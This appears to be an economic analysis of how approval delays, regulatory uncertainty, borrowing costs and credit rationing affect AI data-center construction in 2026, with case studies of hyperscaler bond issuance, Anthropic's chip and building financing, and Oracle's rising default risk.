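A six-month delay costs over 600 times as much at the end of a project as at the beginning. A slow county board therefore does far less harm than a substation that arrives after the tenant's chips. An unexpected delay also does more harm than an expected one of the same length, because developers can plan around a wait they know about. Unexpected delays are hard to avoid because buyers order chips so far ahead.

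These calculations describe a marginal project, one that would only just have broken even. Many current projects may be far more profitable. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that a data center built around Nvidia's racks could earn back its cost in about one year at current on-demand prices. At that rate, a dollar of equipment earns roughly a dollar a year, more than three times what the illustrative campus needs. The actual return is likely to be lower, because customers who sign long contracts probably pay less than the on-demand price and prices should fall as more capacity opens.

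Six idle months would cost a company with such a profitable project nearly half the purchase price in missed earnings. But the company would still build, because it would earn a dollar a year, far more than the roughly 33 cents that the delayed campus requires. As long as returns stay this high, delays will mostly postpone data centers rather than prevent them.

A delay causes a shortfall on any given date even if no project is cancelled. If the capital stock is growing by 50% a year and every project opens six months late, the stock will always be 18% smaller than it would have been. If only one project in five is late, the stock will be about 4% smaller.

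Slow approval delays some projects and discourages others, and research on housing has separated the two effects. Stuart Gabriel and Edward Kung, whose findings appear in Marginal Revolution's *Approval timelines really matter for housing* (2024), estimated the effect of making approval times 25% shorter and less uncertain. Finishing existing projects sooner would raise the rate of housing production by 11.9%. The increase would be 33% with the new projects that faster approval would encourage, so almost two-thirds of it would come from projects that slow approval had discouraged. That share is probably lower for AI data centers while their returns are so high, but it could rise quickly if computing prices fell.

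A delayed AI release reduces investment in the same way as a late power connection, except that the chips are rarely idle, because a laboratory that holds back a new model can use them for research or to serve an older one. If a company expected, when it bought its chips, that a three-month delay would cut their earnings by a quarter during those months, its optimal stock of chips would fall by about 3%. If it expected the chips to earn nothing during those months, the optimal stock would fall by 12%.

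### A refusal and a limit on sites

When a local government turns a project down, the developer loses what it has spent on that site and tries somewhere else. Suppose that it spends 5% of a campus's cost before each decision, and that governments refuse 30% of applications. For every seven campuses it completes, it has paid for three failures. The extra cost per completed campus is:

Share spent before the decision × refusal rate / (1 − refusal rate)

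That comes to 5% × 0.3/0.7, or 2.1%. If the developer treats this 2.1% as part of the price of a campus, the optimal number of campuses falls by about 3%.

Even this probably overstates the cost of a typical refusal. For the hypothetical campus, 5% would be $410 million, close to what the developer has committed after signing its grid contracts. The developer had only about $2 million at stake at the county board's hearing. Refusing 30% of projects at that stage would add less than $1 million to the cost of each completed campus, or about 0.01%. A developer loses far more if a court cancels its permit after it has bought transformers than if a board refuses the project at the start.

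A rise in the refusal rate adds more to costs when the rate is already high. If governments refused 80% of applications, the developer would pay for four failures for each success. With 5% of a campus's cost spent before each decision, a completed campus would cost 20% more and the optimal number of campuses would fall by 24%.

This assumes that another site is always available. If only a fixed number of places have both power and permission, spending more on applications won't produce another campus. A refusal then limits how many campuses can be built, and the loss depends on what the missing campus would have earned.

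Economists measure that loss with a shadow price, the value of relaxing a limit by one unit. Suppose the available sites can hold only 80% of the optimal capital. Computing power is then scarcer, so the last campus earns 32.9 cents a year per dollar of capital instead of 28.3 cents. Permission for one more $8.2 billion campus is worth about $370 million a year while the shortage lasts. A developer who expected it to last five years could afford to pay around $1.5 billion for the permission alone.

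An early refusal costs a developer $2 million if it can move the project to the next county, and well over $1 billion if it has no alternative site. The number of refused projects is therefore a poor measure of the economic effect of refusals unless one also knows how many alternatives the developers had.

Land prices offer one way to measure how much approval is worth to developers, and the method has worked for housing. Soltas and Gruber (2026), in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, studied Los Angeles, where some landowners obtain permits in advance and sell the land ready to build on. They compared listings of the same land before and after approval and found that developers pay 50% more, or $48 per square foot, for approved land. Approval also raised the chance of finishing construction within four years of purchase by 10 percentage points, from about one in three.

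That premium covers the landowner's permitting expenses, the time saved and the lower risk of failure. It measures well what permission is worth to a builder, but it doesn't show how much of that value comes from a limit on the number of permits. For data centers, the size of the premium would be better evidence of such a limit. A 50% premium on the hypothetical campus's farmland would be about $15 million, which would barely matter to the developer. If developers regularly paid hundreds of millions of dollars extra for sites with permission and power, the supply of those sites would almost certainly be a serious limit on construction.

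### Uncertain rules and the value of waiting

A proposed rule can reduce construction before it is adopted. Suppose a state is considering new charges for large electricity users and will decide in a year. A company can spend 100 now on a data center that will be worth 130 if the state rejects the charges and 80 if it adopts them. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the data center is worth 105 on average, and building now yields an expected profit of 5.

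The company could also wait for the decision and build only if the news is good. It then has a 50% chance of making 30, a year later. At an interest rate of 10%, that is worth:

0.5 × (130 − 100) / 1.1 = 13.6

Waiting is worth 8.6 more than building now, even though building now would be profitable. The gain comes entirely from avoiding the bad outcome. If the two possible values were 110 and 100, the average would still be 105, but waiting would be worth only 4.5 and the company should build now. A state could therefore delay construction by making the future harder to predict, even if the average cost it imposes stayed the same.

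Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that waiting has this value only if the company can't recover its money after building and could build later instead. In the example, the company should build immediately only if the data center costs less than about 84. Under the usual rule, which is to invest whenever the expected value exceeds the cost, it would build at any cost below 105.

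McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, extended the idea to a project whose value changes continually. They found that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed the approach in an influential 1994 book. When the cost is fixed, the rule is to invest once

Value / cost = b / (b − 1)

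where b is the positive solution of

½σ²b(b − 1) + gb = r

Here σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, g is the rate at which the value is expected to grow, and r is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 10%, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Situation | Yearly fluctuation (σ) | Expected growth (g) | Value needed per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate uncertainty | 20% | 0% | $1.56 |
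| High uncertainty | 40% | 0% | $2.38 |
| High uncertainty, with rivals eroding the opportunity | 40% | −25% | $1.29 |

The last row is probably closest to the AI industry. McDonald and Siegel discuss companies that can earn high profits only until competitors catch up, and so would lose too much by waiting long. In the simpler example, the company should build now if it expects rivals to take more than 8.6 of the value while it waits. The speed of AI spending suggests many companies believe they are in that position.

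Some kinds of uncertainty encourage construction. McDonald and Siegel (1982), the working-paper version, includes a risk that the opportunity will suddenly become worthless. Raising this risk has the same effect as raising the interest rate, which makes waiting less attractive. If there is a 20% chance each year that a county will stop accepting new data centers, the threshold in the high-uncertainty case falls from $2.38 to $1.67. A proposed moratorium that exempts existing projects may therefore set off a rush of applications. But if a new rule might apply to data centers that are already running, developers have good reason to wait.

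Developers can also prepare while they wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, points out that a small early investment can be worthwhile if it improves the choices available later. The hypothetical developer does something similar by spending $2 million on a land option and a power study. It can then build quickly if the rules turn out to be favorable, and it loses little if they don't. This is one reason lists of announced data centers include so many projects that may never go ahead.

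Power companies may be the ones that wait to invest. Their plants are also expensive, slow to build and impossible to move, and they don't know how many of the announced data centers will need electricity. According to *AI for AI*, PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 GW, mostly because of data centers. Its July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new supply for 2028–29. If power companies are waiting for more certainty, data-center developers will face a delay.

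The theory is much clearer than the size of these effects in practice. Pindyck admitted in 1990 that there was little evidence on how large the effect was, and he called the gap between theory and evidence disturbing. The calculations show why a company might turn down a profitable project, but they can't show how many data-center companies have done so.

### Expensive money and refused credit

A rise in interest rates and a refusal to lend can reduce construction by the same amount, but only the refusal leaves it below its economic level.

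The general interest rate rises when savers want a higher return or more borrowers compete for funds, and borrowing then costs everyone more. A data center that earned enough at the old rate may no longer be worth building, so the economic level of construction itself falls. Companies that build less as a result are responding correctly to the higher cost.

Credit rationing means that lenders refuse to provide more money at any interest rate the borrower would accept. The company's optimal investment doesn't change, but the company can't reach it. Suppose the illustrative company wants to own $100 billion of data centers but can raise only $85 billion. Another dollar invested would earn 31.6 cents a year and cost 28.3 cents. The company would therefore pay interest of up to 13.2% instead of 10% to borrow more, but lenders refuse even at that rate.

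If the required return had risen to 13.2% across the whole economy, the company would also have stopped at $85 billion, so an outsider could not tell from its spending alone whether lenders had refused it more money or the required return had risen. Better evidence of a refusal would be a borrower that offered to pay a higher interest rate and still got no loan, or a company that gave up projects with returns well above the market rate.

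A lender may refuse a loan even when the borrower offers to pay a higher interest rate. A higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, and it tends to drive away careful borrowers and attract those willing to gamble. Beyond some point, raising the rate would add more to the lender's expected losses than to its income. A bank may also limit how much it lends to one company or industry, however good the next project looks.

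A rise in the credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays above the yield on government debt, falls between these two cases. If AI companies have become more likely to default, the higher spread reflects a real cost and lowers the optimum. But if lenders have grown more nervous about the same risk, it keeps companies' investment below the optimum. A spread usually reflects some of both, and the two are hard to separate.

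Wachter and Wachter leave out rationing, but they consider how an AI boom could raise the return that investors require. In a version of their model where AI eventually makes up almost the whole economy, the risk-free interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about 3 points. If the illustrative company's required return rose by the full 3.5 points, its optimal stock would fall by 16%. Such an increase is a distant prospect while the AI sector is still small.

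Pindyck describes work by Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross showing that lower expected interest rates need not speed up long-lived projects, because they also reduce what a company loses by waiting. Unpredictable rates can discourage investment even if the average rate stays the same. This should matter more for buildings and power plants than for chips, which go out of date if a company waits too long to use them.

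### Why the pressures do not simply add up

Estimating the effect of each pressure separately and adding the results would usually give the wrong total, because every data center needs chips, a site and money, and the scarcest of these limits how fast data centers can be built.

Suppose that companies would ideally build 100 campuses, but there are only enough chips for 70, approved sites for 80 and credit for 85. Companies build 70, because each campus needs all three, so the shortfall is 30. Adding the separate shortfalls of 30, 20 and 15 would give 65, which counts some campuses more than once. If local governments refused another ten sites after protests, companies would still build 70. The shadow price of a site is zero because, with chips for only 70 campuses, an additional site would not increase construction.

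With more chips, the industry could build ten more campuses before it ran out of sites. Refusals that had seemed harmless would then start to limit construction. Approving more sites today might likewise have no effect until the chip shortage ended.

In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) in May, a policymaker pointed to sharply higher prices for chips and other high-tech equipment and to rising wages in specialized construction trades. Companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-center plans but had carried out only a small part of them. The higher prices and wages show that chips and skilled workers are in short supply, but sites could be scarce too, since different companies can run short of different things.

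Higher interest rates can also leave construction unchanged when another limit is already in force. If the available sites have room for only 80% of the optimal capital, the required return could rise by 4.5 percentage points before companies wanted fewer campuses than the sites allow. Until then, the higher rate would reduce what developers are willing to pay for a site but not how much they build. Cheaper credit would likewise mostly enrich the owners of approved land.

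One pressure can also make another worse. Loans and leases often set deadlines, and if the developer misses one, the lender may be able to withdraw or the tenant to leave. Suppose a developer has waited to order its chips, so that a six-month delay would reduce the optimal number of campuses by only 2%. If the delay breaches a condition of the loan and the developer has to borrow again at 3 percentage points more, the reduction is 16%. If no other lender will finance the project, the developer loses the campus entirely.

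Uncertainty can also weaken measures meant to encourage construction. A developer who is waiting to learn whether a state will restrict data centers may not respond to a slightly lower interest rate, because a lower rate doesn't remove the risk of building in the wrong place. Pindyck argues that when the future is very uncertain, tax breaks and similar incentives may have to be very large to have much effect. A state that wants data centers could encourage more construction by settling its rules early, even if they are fairly strict, than by adding another subsidy.

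## Do borrowing costs and scarce credit slow construction?

Borrowing has become more expensive for AI companies, but through the autumn of 2026 the higher cost did not visibly slow the largest builders. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could still raise tens of billions of dollars at a time. Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and the developers that build for AI laboratories depend much more on lenders. By November, some banks were reluctant to finance more AI projects even with a guarantee from a large technology company.

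### From cash to debt

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centers with operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs. Quarterly filings analyzed by Epoch AI show that five hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow grew by about 23%. The ratio of capital expenditure to cash flow therefore rose by 38% a year. At that pace, a company whose capital expenditure equals half its cash flow would be spending all of it about two years later. Extrapolating these trends, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

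Capital expenditure did overtake operating cash flow, perhaps a quarter early, in the second quarter according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). In *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, Ehsan (2026) counted $556.9 billion of capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, against $542.9 billion of operating cash flow.

Both trends had also moved in the wrong direction. According to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), four large cloud companies spent 108% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, while their operating cash flow rose by only 10.4%. Their combined free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was about −$25 billion. Alphabet and Meta ran short much sooner than their own trends implied:

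| Company | When spending would exceed cash flow, on Epoch AI's trends | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already had by early 2026 | Free cash flow of −$5.4 billion in its latest reported quarter |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Negative in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative from the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter of 2026 |
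| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still positive, at $18.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |

The companies covered part of the gap by paying their shareholders less. Ehsan found that they spent $13.6 billion on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet bought back no shares and raised $85 billion by selling new ones, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*.

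The companies also borrowed. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists 2026 bond sales by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that add up to about $229 billion. Microsoft sold another $25 billion at the end of October, in its first dollar bond sale since 2017. The combined $254 billion is about a third of what the five companies expected to spend in 2026. Advisor Perspectives calculated a similar share for 2025, when the companies borrowed $136 billion. Borrowing has therefore grown roughly in line with construction, but bond investors have had to supply almost twice as much money as in 2025.

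The companies can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because they pay for a chip at once but count its cost against profits over several years. All five remain profitable. Brill, who manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, calculates that their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029.

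### How companies arrange the debt

Ordinary bonds are the largest source of borrowed money. The hyperscalers sold over $100 billion of them in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks. Most of those bonds run for more than five years, so a rise in interest rates increases the cost of new projects but not earlier ones.

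Hyperscalers also finance data centers through separate companies, which keeps most of the debt off their own balance sheets. A hyperscaler and outside investors set up a company to own a data center. The hyperscaler typically keeps a minority stake and signs a long lease, and the company borrows from private credit funds and insurers against the future rent. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler takes on an obligation much like debt without reporting it as debt.

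The arrangement probably raised interest costs for Meta's Hyperion campus. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that lenders wanted 20 years of rent, while Meta wanted to be able to leave sooner. Meta therefore signed five four-year leases and promised to make up the difference if it left and the campus sold for less than an agreed minimum. The joint venture pays 6.58% on its $27 billion of debt, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. That adds more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the debt.

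Meta chose to pay the extra point, so it is a poor example of a company short of credit. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes the choice to concern about Meta's share price, since investors value the company like a software company and might value it less if it carried an infrastructure company's debt.

In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp estimates the size of each kind of debt. Hyperscalers owe about $520 billion on ordinary bonds, and loans to particular data centers total about $250 billion. Private credit adds perhaps $200 billion, which is Hepp's own estimate because nobody observes the total. Infrastructure and asset-backed securities account for $60 billion, and loans secured on chips and similar assets for $35 billion. These sums exclude roughly $675 billion of leases that hyperscalers have signed but that have not yet begun.

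Hyperscalers are likely to rely more on outside money. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that their computing needs will require $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, with more than half coming from outside investors. Private credit funds would supply about $800 billion.

### How Anthropic borrowed for chips and buildings

Anthropic's case suggests that a young company can get this kind of finance. It announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's sales rose sharply.

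About $34.5 billion of it pays for chips. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose, borrows the money and buys more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips (TPUs). It leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never have much more at stake than the value of the equipment that secures their loans.

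The debt has three tranches, or slices with different terms:

| Tranche | Amount | Yearly interest | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Broadcom, which helps make the chips, provides the backstop. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy the racks. The money from a sale goes first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom then covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

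If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get that $20 billion plus $10 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion.

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, a difference of $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. The A2 lenders have Broadcom's backstop, but they also get repaid first, so Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as the most the backstop could be worth to investors.

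The gap also doesn't measure how much Anthropic could have borrowed alone. Lenders relied on Anthropic and its chips for only 13% of the money. Without the backstop, they might have refused to lend the other $30 billion at any interest rate, in which case the backstop's main effect was to make the purchase possible. The gap doesn't measure what the backstop costs Broadcom either, and Broadcom may recover some of that cost in the price of its chips. Finally, the gap combines every reason Anthropic might stop paying, from weak demand to a delayed model release.

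Five project companies borrowed the other $15.2 billion to construct data-center buildings with a combined IT load of 1.43 GW. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

| Project | Developer | IT load | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
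| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |

At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, buildings and power works cost about $15.6 million per megawatt of IT load. The average debt of $10.6 million per megawatt would cover 68% of that, just under the 70% to 80% that lenders usually provide, so the guarantees don't seem to have persuaded lenders to finance an unusually large share of the cost.

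Lake Mariner's debt carries an interest rate of 7.75%, which is high for a project backed by Google. Google's backing takes effect only when the lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings, and Epoch AI suspects that part of the rate compensates them for the risk of a late opening.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's sales had risen to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, so it could support far larger loans than when it announced the plan. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, which arranged the chip deal, intend to finance more than 20 GW in the same way through 2028.

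The case is strong evidence that lenders will finance a laboratory when a large supplier shares the risk, but it is less certain that they could do so for 20 GW. At the proportions of the first deal, 20 GW of chips would require up to $690 billion of debt and $580 billion of guarantees from Broadcom, although repayments would keep the amount outstanding at any one time below that. As the Chicago Booth article points out, Broadcom earns much of its money from AI chips, so a collapse in demand could weaken it just as lenders called on its guarantees. Epoch AI published its analysis in August 2026, before the worst of the year's market turmoil.

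### Signs of strain

Demand for hyperscalers' bonds had already weakened by then. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) cites a calculation by Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, that investors placed nearly $5 of orders for every dollar of bonds hyperscalers offered in February. By July, that had fallen to less than $2. For all highly rated companies, orders per dollar of bonds fell by only about 50 cents, which suggests that investors were tired of AI debt in particular. Apollo arranges private loans that compete with bonds, but Amazon's bond sales support Slok's figures. Amazon received orders for 3.2 times the bonds on offer in March but only 2.5 times in July, when it had to add 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points of interest to its longest-term bonds.

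Amazon still sold all $25 billion. Under the user-cost formula, raising its required return by the full 0.2 points would reduce its optimal number of campuses by only about 1%. Orders also overstate what investors want to buy, since many ask for more than they expect to receive. The ratio is better evidence of how close companies are to the limit of what investors will lend than of how much construction they have given up.

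By September, bond buyers had begun to treat AI companies separately from other borrowers. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) found that portfolio managers were worried about the amount of debt still to come, which Goldman Sachs expected to reach $420 billion in 2027, but not about hyperscalers defaulting. Some were reconsidering how much debt they could hold from one group of companies. Such limits could make it hard for AI companies to borrow enough, even at high interest rates.

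Next, in October, Meta's shares fell 7% in a day after it reported its third-quarter results, and Alphabet's fell nearly 13% in a week. On November 5, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost $2.5 trillion of market value. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported four days later that some banks that had been competing for AI deals a few weeks earlier no longer wanted to finance more of them, even with guarantees from leading technology companies.

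Those banks' reluctance is the closest thing yet to credit rationing, because guarantees are supposed to make loans safe enough for cautious lenders. But the report relies on unnamed sources and does not identify a borrower that failed to find another lender.

Oracle has the most obvious problem. Investors can insure its bonds against default, and the insurance costs more when they think a default is more likely. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* reported in July that the price of five-year cover had reached a record 2.12% of the insured amount per year. On December 4 it reached 3.85%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day after reports that OpenAI, one of its main customers, had missed its quarterly sales goal by nearly 20%.

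A common rule converts that price into a probability. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money after a default, insurers lose 60%, and the yearly chance of default is:

Price of insurance / share lost = 3.85% / 0.6 = 6.4%

Over five years, that adds up to about a 27% chance of default, compared with 16% in July. The true chance is probably lower, since sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk. Even so, a company whose required return rose by 1.7 percentage points, as much as the price of Oracle's insurance did, would want to build 8% to 9% fewer campuses.

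The interest rates on AI debt now vary widely:

| Debt | Yearly rate | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chips, tranche A2 | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Meta's Hyperion campus | 6.58% | Meta's leases and guarantee |
| Lake Mariner | 7.75% | Google, once the lease begins |
| Oracle's bonds due in 2031 | 8.47% | Oracle |
| Anthropic's chips, tranche B | 8.5% | Anthropic and its chips |

The Oracle figure is the yield investors earned in December 2026, while the others date from when the borrowers raised the money. Oracle is an established company with an investment-grade rating, meaning S&P considers its debt relatively safe. Yet investors now require almost as high a yield to hold its bonds as the B lenders required to rely on Anthropic.

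Most large companies face nothing like this. Brill reported at the end of November that highly rated American companies paid slightly less than 0.8 percentage points more than the government to borrow, and that AI borrowing had not yet raised that spread. Their total borrowing costs were still high by the standards of the past decade, mainly because yields on government debt were high. Higher government yields lower the economic level of construction rather than adding to the shortfall.

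### Has a shortage of money stopped a project?

Total spending shows no sign that borrowing costs or scarce credit have slowed construction. Fitzgerald counted more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, a record. That is weak evidence about the most recent months, because companies order equipment long before they pay for it. If lenders refused to fund a project in November 2026, most of the resulting drop in spending would come in 2027 and 2028.

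Individual projects have run into trouble, but the causes are mixed. Crusoe "paused" a data center in Wyoming after failing to win customers, including Google (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*). A developer without a tenant usually can't borrow either, so if Crusoe had asked a bank for the money first, the pause might have been blamed on tight credit.

Mark (2026), in the investment-blog post *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*, reported in October that three other companies, AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy, had paused or withdrawn plans to sell shares to the public. Their wealthy backers (Blackstone, Nvidia and SoftBank) may fund their projects until the market recovers, so the delayed share sales are only an early warning of slower construction. The post doesn't link them to any halted building work.

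Banks can also limit credit for construction even if no borrower defaults. They often lend for construction and then sell the debt to other investors, which frees them to lend again. In August, a group led by Morgan Stanley planned to do this with $15 billion of debt for a Texas campus that Anthropic will use. According to *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), the debt is below investment grade despite Google's support, and the banks are increasingly unwilling to keep such loans. If investors won't buy the debt, the banks must either hold it or sell it at a loss, and both leave them with less capacity to lend for the next campus.

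None of these cases shows a developer abandoning a campus because nobody would lend to it. Such a case would be hard to find, since a project that never gets a loan can stay on lists of announced data centers for years. According to the Chicago Booth article, trouble is likely to emerge gradually, through failed refinancing, weaker fundraising and delayed projects. The withdrawn share sales and the banks' reluctance fit the beginning of that pattern.

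### How companies usually respond to expensive money

Economists have long disagreed about whether a lack of cash holds back investment. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, studied 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They reasoned that a company with good projects and limited access to credit would pay out little of its profit, because its own cash would be its cheapest source of money. They then estimated an equation of this form:

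Investment / capital = a + b × Q + c × (cash flow / capital)

Q compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and is used as a measure of how promising its investment opportunities are. If every company could borrow freely, cash flow should make little difference to investment once Q is known, and c should be close to zero. An extra dollar of cash flow went with about 46 cents of extra investment at the companies that paid the smallest dividends, and 23 cents at those that paid the most. Fazzari and colleagues concluded that the low-dividend companies were short of outside finance.

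Kaplan and Zingales (1997) challenged this in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* They read the annual reports and financial statements of the 49 companies with the lowest dividends in the first study. There was any question about whether a company could have found the money to invest more in only 15% of the yearly observations. The companies in the best financial health showed the strongest link between cash flow and investment, the opposite of what the first study implied. One possible reason is that managers also learn from strong cash flow that their products are selling, and share prices reflect this imperfectly.

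The objection applies directly to hyperscalers. They are keeping their cash because they want to build, as Kaplan and Zingales would expect, so their low payouts to shareholders don't show that they are short of credit. Those payouts are now only 9% of operating cash flow, the lowest share in at least 15 years. But Microsoft cut its share buybacks while it still had cash to spare, and Meta held over $82 billion of cash and securities when its free cash flow turned negative (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). If a lack of cash were holding hyperscalers back, their spending could hardly have doubled in a year when their cash flow grew by a tenth.

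Surveys also suggest that moderate changes in interest rates have little effect. Sharpe and Suarez, economists at the Federal Reserve, analyzed a 2012 survey of more than 500 chief financial officers. Only 16% said their companies would cut investment if borrowing costs rose by one percentage point, and another 15% said they would if costs rose by two. Many of those whose companies would not cut investment said this was because they had plenty of cash. Companies that expected faster sales growth were less sensitive to interest rates.

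Hyperscalers still expect fast growth, but most no longer have cash left over after paying for construction, so they may respond to higher borrowing costs more than the survey implies. The response could also take years. Gormsen and Huber find that companies are slow to change their hurdle rates, the minimum returns they require from investments, so managers may keep approving projects at the old rates until lenders refuse to fund them. Construction could then fall suddenly, after a long period in which higher borrowing costs seemed to have little effect.

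### Which borrowers are exposed

Microsoft is the least exposed to borrowing costs, since its operations still pay for its construction. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta need outside money, but they have profitable businesses and can sell shares if bonds become too expensive. A further rise in interest rates would probably reduce their profits before it reduced their building plans.

Oracle has much less room to borrow. 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026) reports that Oracle has $125.3 billion of debt and has committed $288 billion to data-center leases that have not yet started. The company spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in a single quarter, and its managers don't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year. Its debt is rated BBB−, one step above junk. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so a downgrade could force some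 of them to sell Oracle's debt.

A crisis at Oracle would slow the wider boom but not stop it. Oracle's quarterly spending was about 12% of the five companies' combined total. If Oracle had to halve its construction and no rival took over its customers, that total would fall by about 6%. The drop could be smaller, because a customer such as OpenAI might rent capacity from another company instead.

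Smaller cloud companies, which spent about a tenth as much as the five hyperscalers in 2025, are also vulnerable. They often borrow against chips that lose value quickly, and may get the loan only because of a supplier's promise. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, in a deal worth $6.3 billion, which made lenders more willing to accept CoreWeave's chips as collateral. SpaceX, which bought xAI, raised $86 billion from its first public share sale and then sold $25 billion of bonds. However, Ma reported in July that the bonds already traded at yields comparable to junk debt.

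Developers who build for AI laboratories are the most likely to be refused a loan outright. They need a loan for each campus, and most can't replace it with cash from another business. Hyperscalers also rent from developers, so a loss of private credit could delay their capacity even when they could easily borrow more themselves. A rich tenant can sometimes solve the problem by financing the building directly, but this adds the debt to its own accounts.

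### Do lenders charge for permit risk?

Permit risk can raise borrowing costs, because an empty site earns no rent to repay the loan. Suppose lenders see a 5% chance that a court will cancel a project's permit during two years of construction, and expect to lose 40% of the loan if it does. Their expected loss is 2% of the loan, so they would need to charge about one extra percentage point a year during construction to cover it.

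No published interest rate isolates such a charge. Lake Mariner's 7.75% rate includes some payment for possible delays, but it also reflects TeraWulf's finances and the limits of Google's promise. Van Nieuwerburgh lists local opposition among the risks to a project's timing and profit but doesn't estimate what lenders charge for it. The best test would compare loans to similar projects with similar tenants in counties that differ mainly in how likely they are to block construction.

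Lenders seem to avoid most of the risk by waiting. They usually wait for land, power and approvals to be in place before providing most of the money, so if a county refuses a project, the developer loses its early spending and the lenders lose nothing. In Epoch AI's account of the Anthropic sites, developers brought permits and access to power to the deal. Brill reports that investors have recently begun to prefer completed data centers to ones under construction, and want faster repayment and stronger leases. For a developer in a hostile county, the main penalty may therefore be having to spend more of its own money before any lender will commit.

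New restrictions can help the owners of existing data centers. Pape (2026), in *New York's data center freeze misses the credit markets*, notes that the state's July order stopped new projects but did not affect the loans and bonds already financing construction. If fewer competitors can build, existing sites may earn higher rents, which makes their debt safer.

Lenders are more exposed when the rules change after they have committed. In August, BloombergNEF analysts warned that a pause in Texas put 20% of planned American capacity at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). At the time, banks were trying to sell the $15 billion of debt on Anthropic's Texas campus. Reuters also found that November's congressional election results had made lenders more anxious about oversight of data centers. But lenders may not examine political risk closely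 in every deal. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that a lender who plans to sell a loan has less reason to check it carefully, and that could include checking whether the permits would survive a lawsuit.

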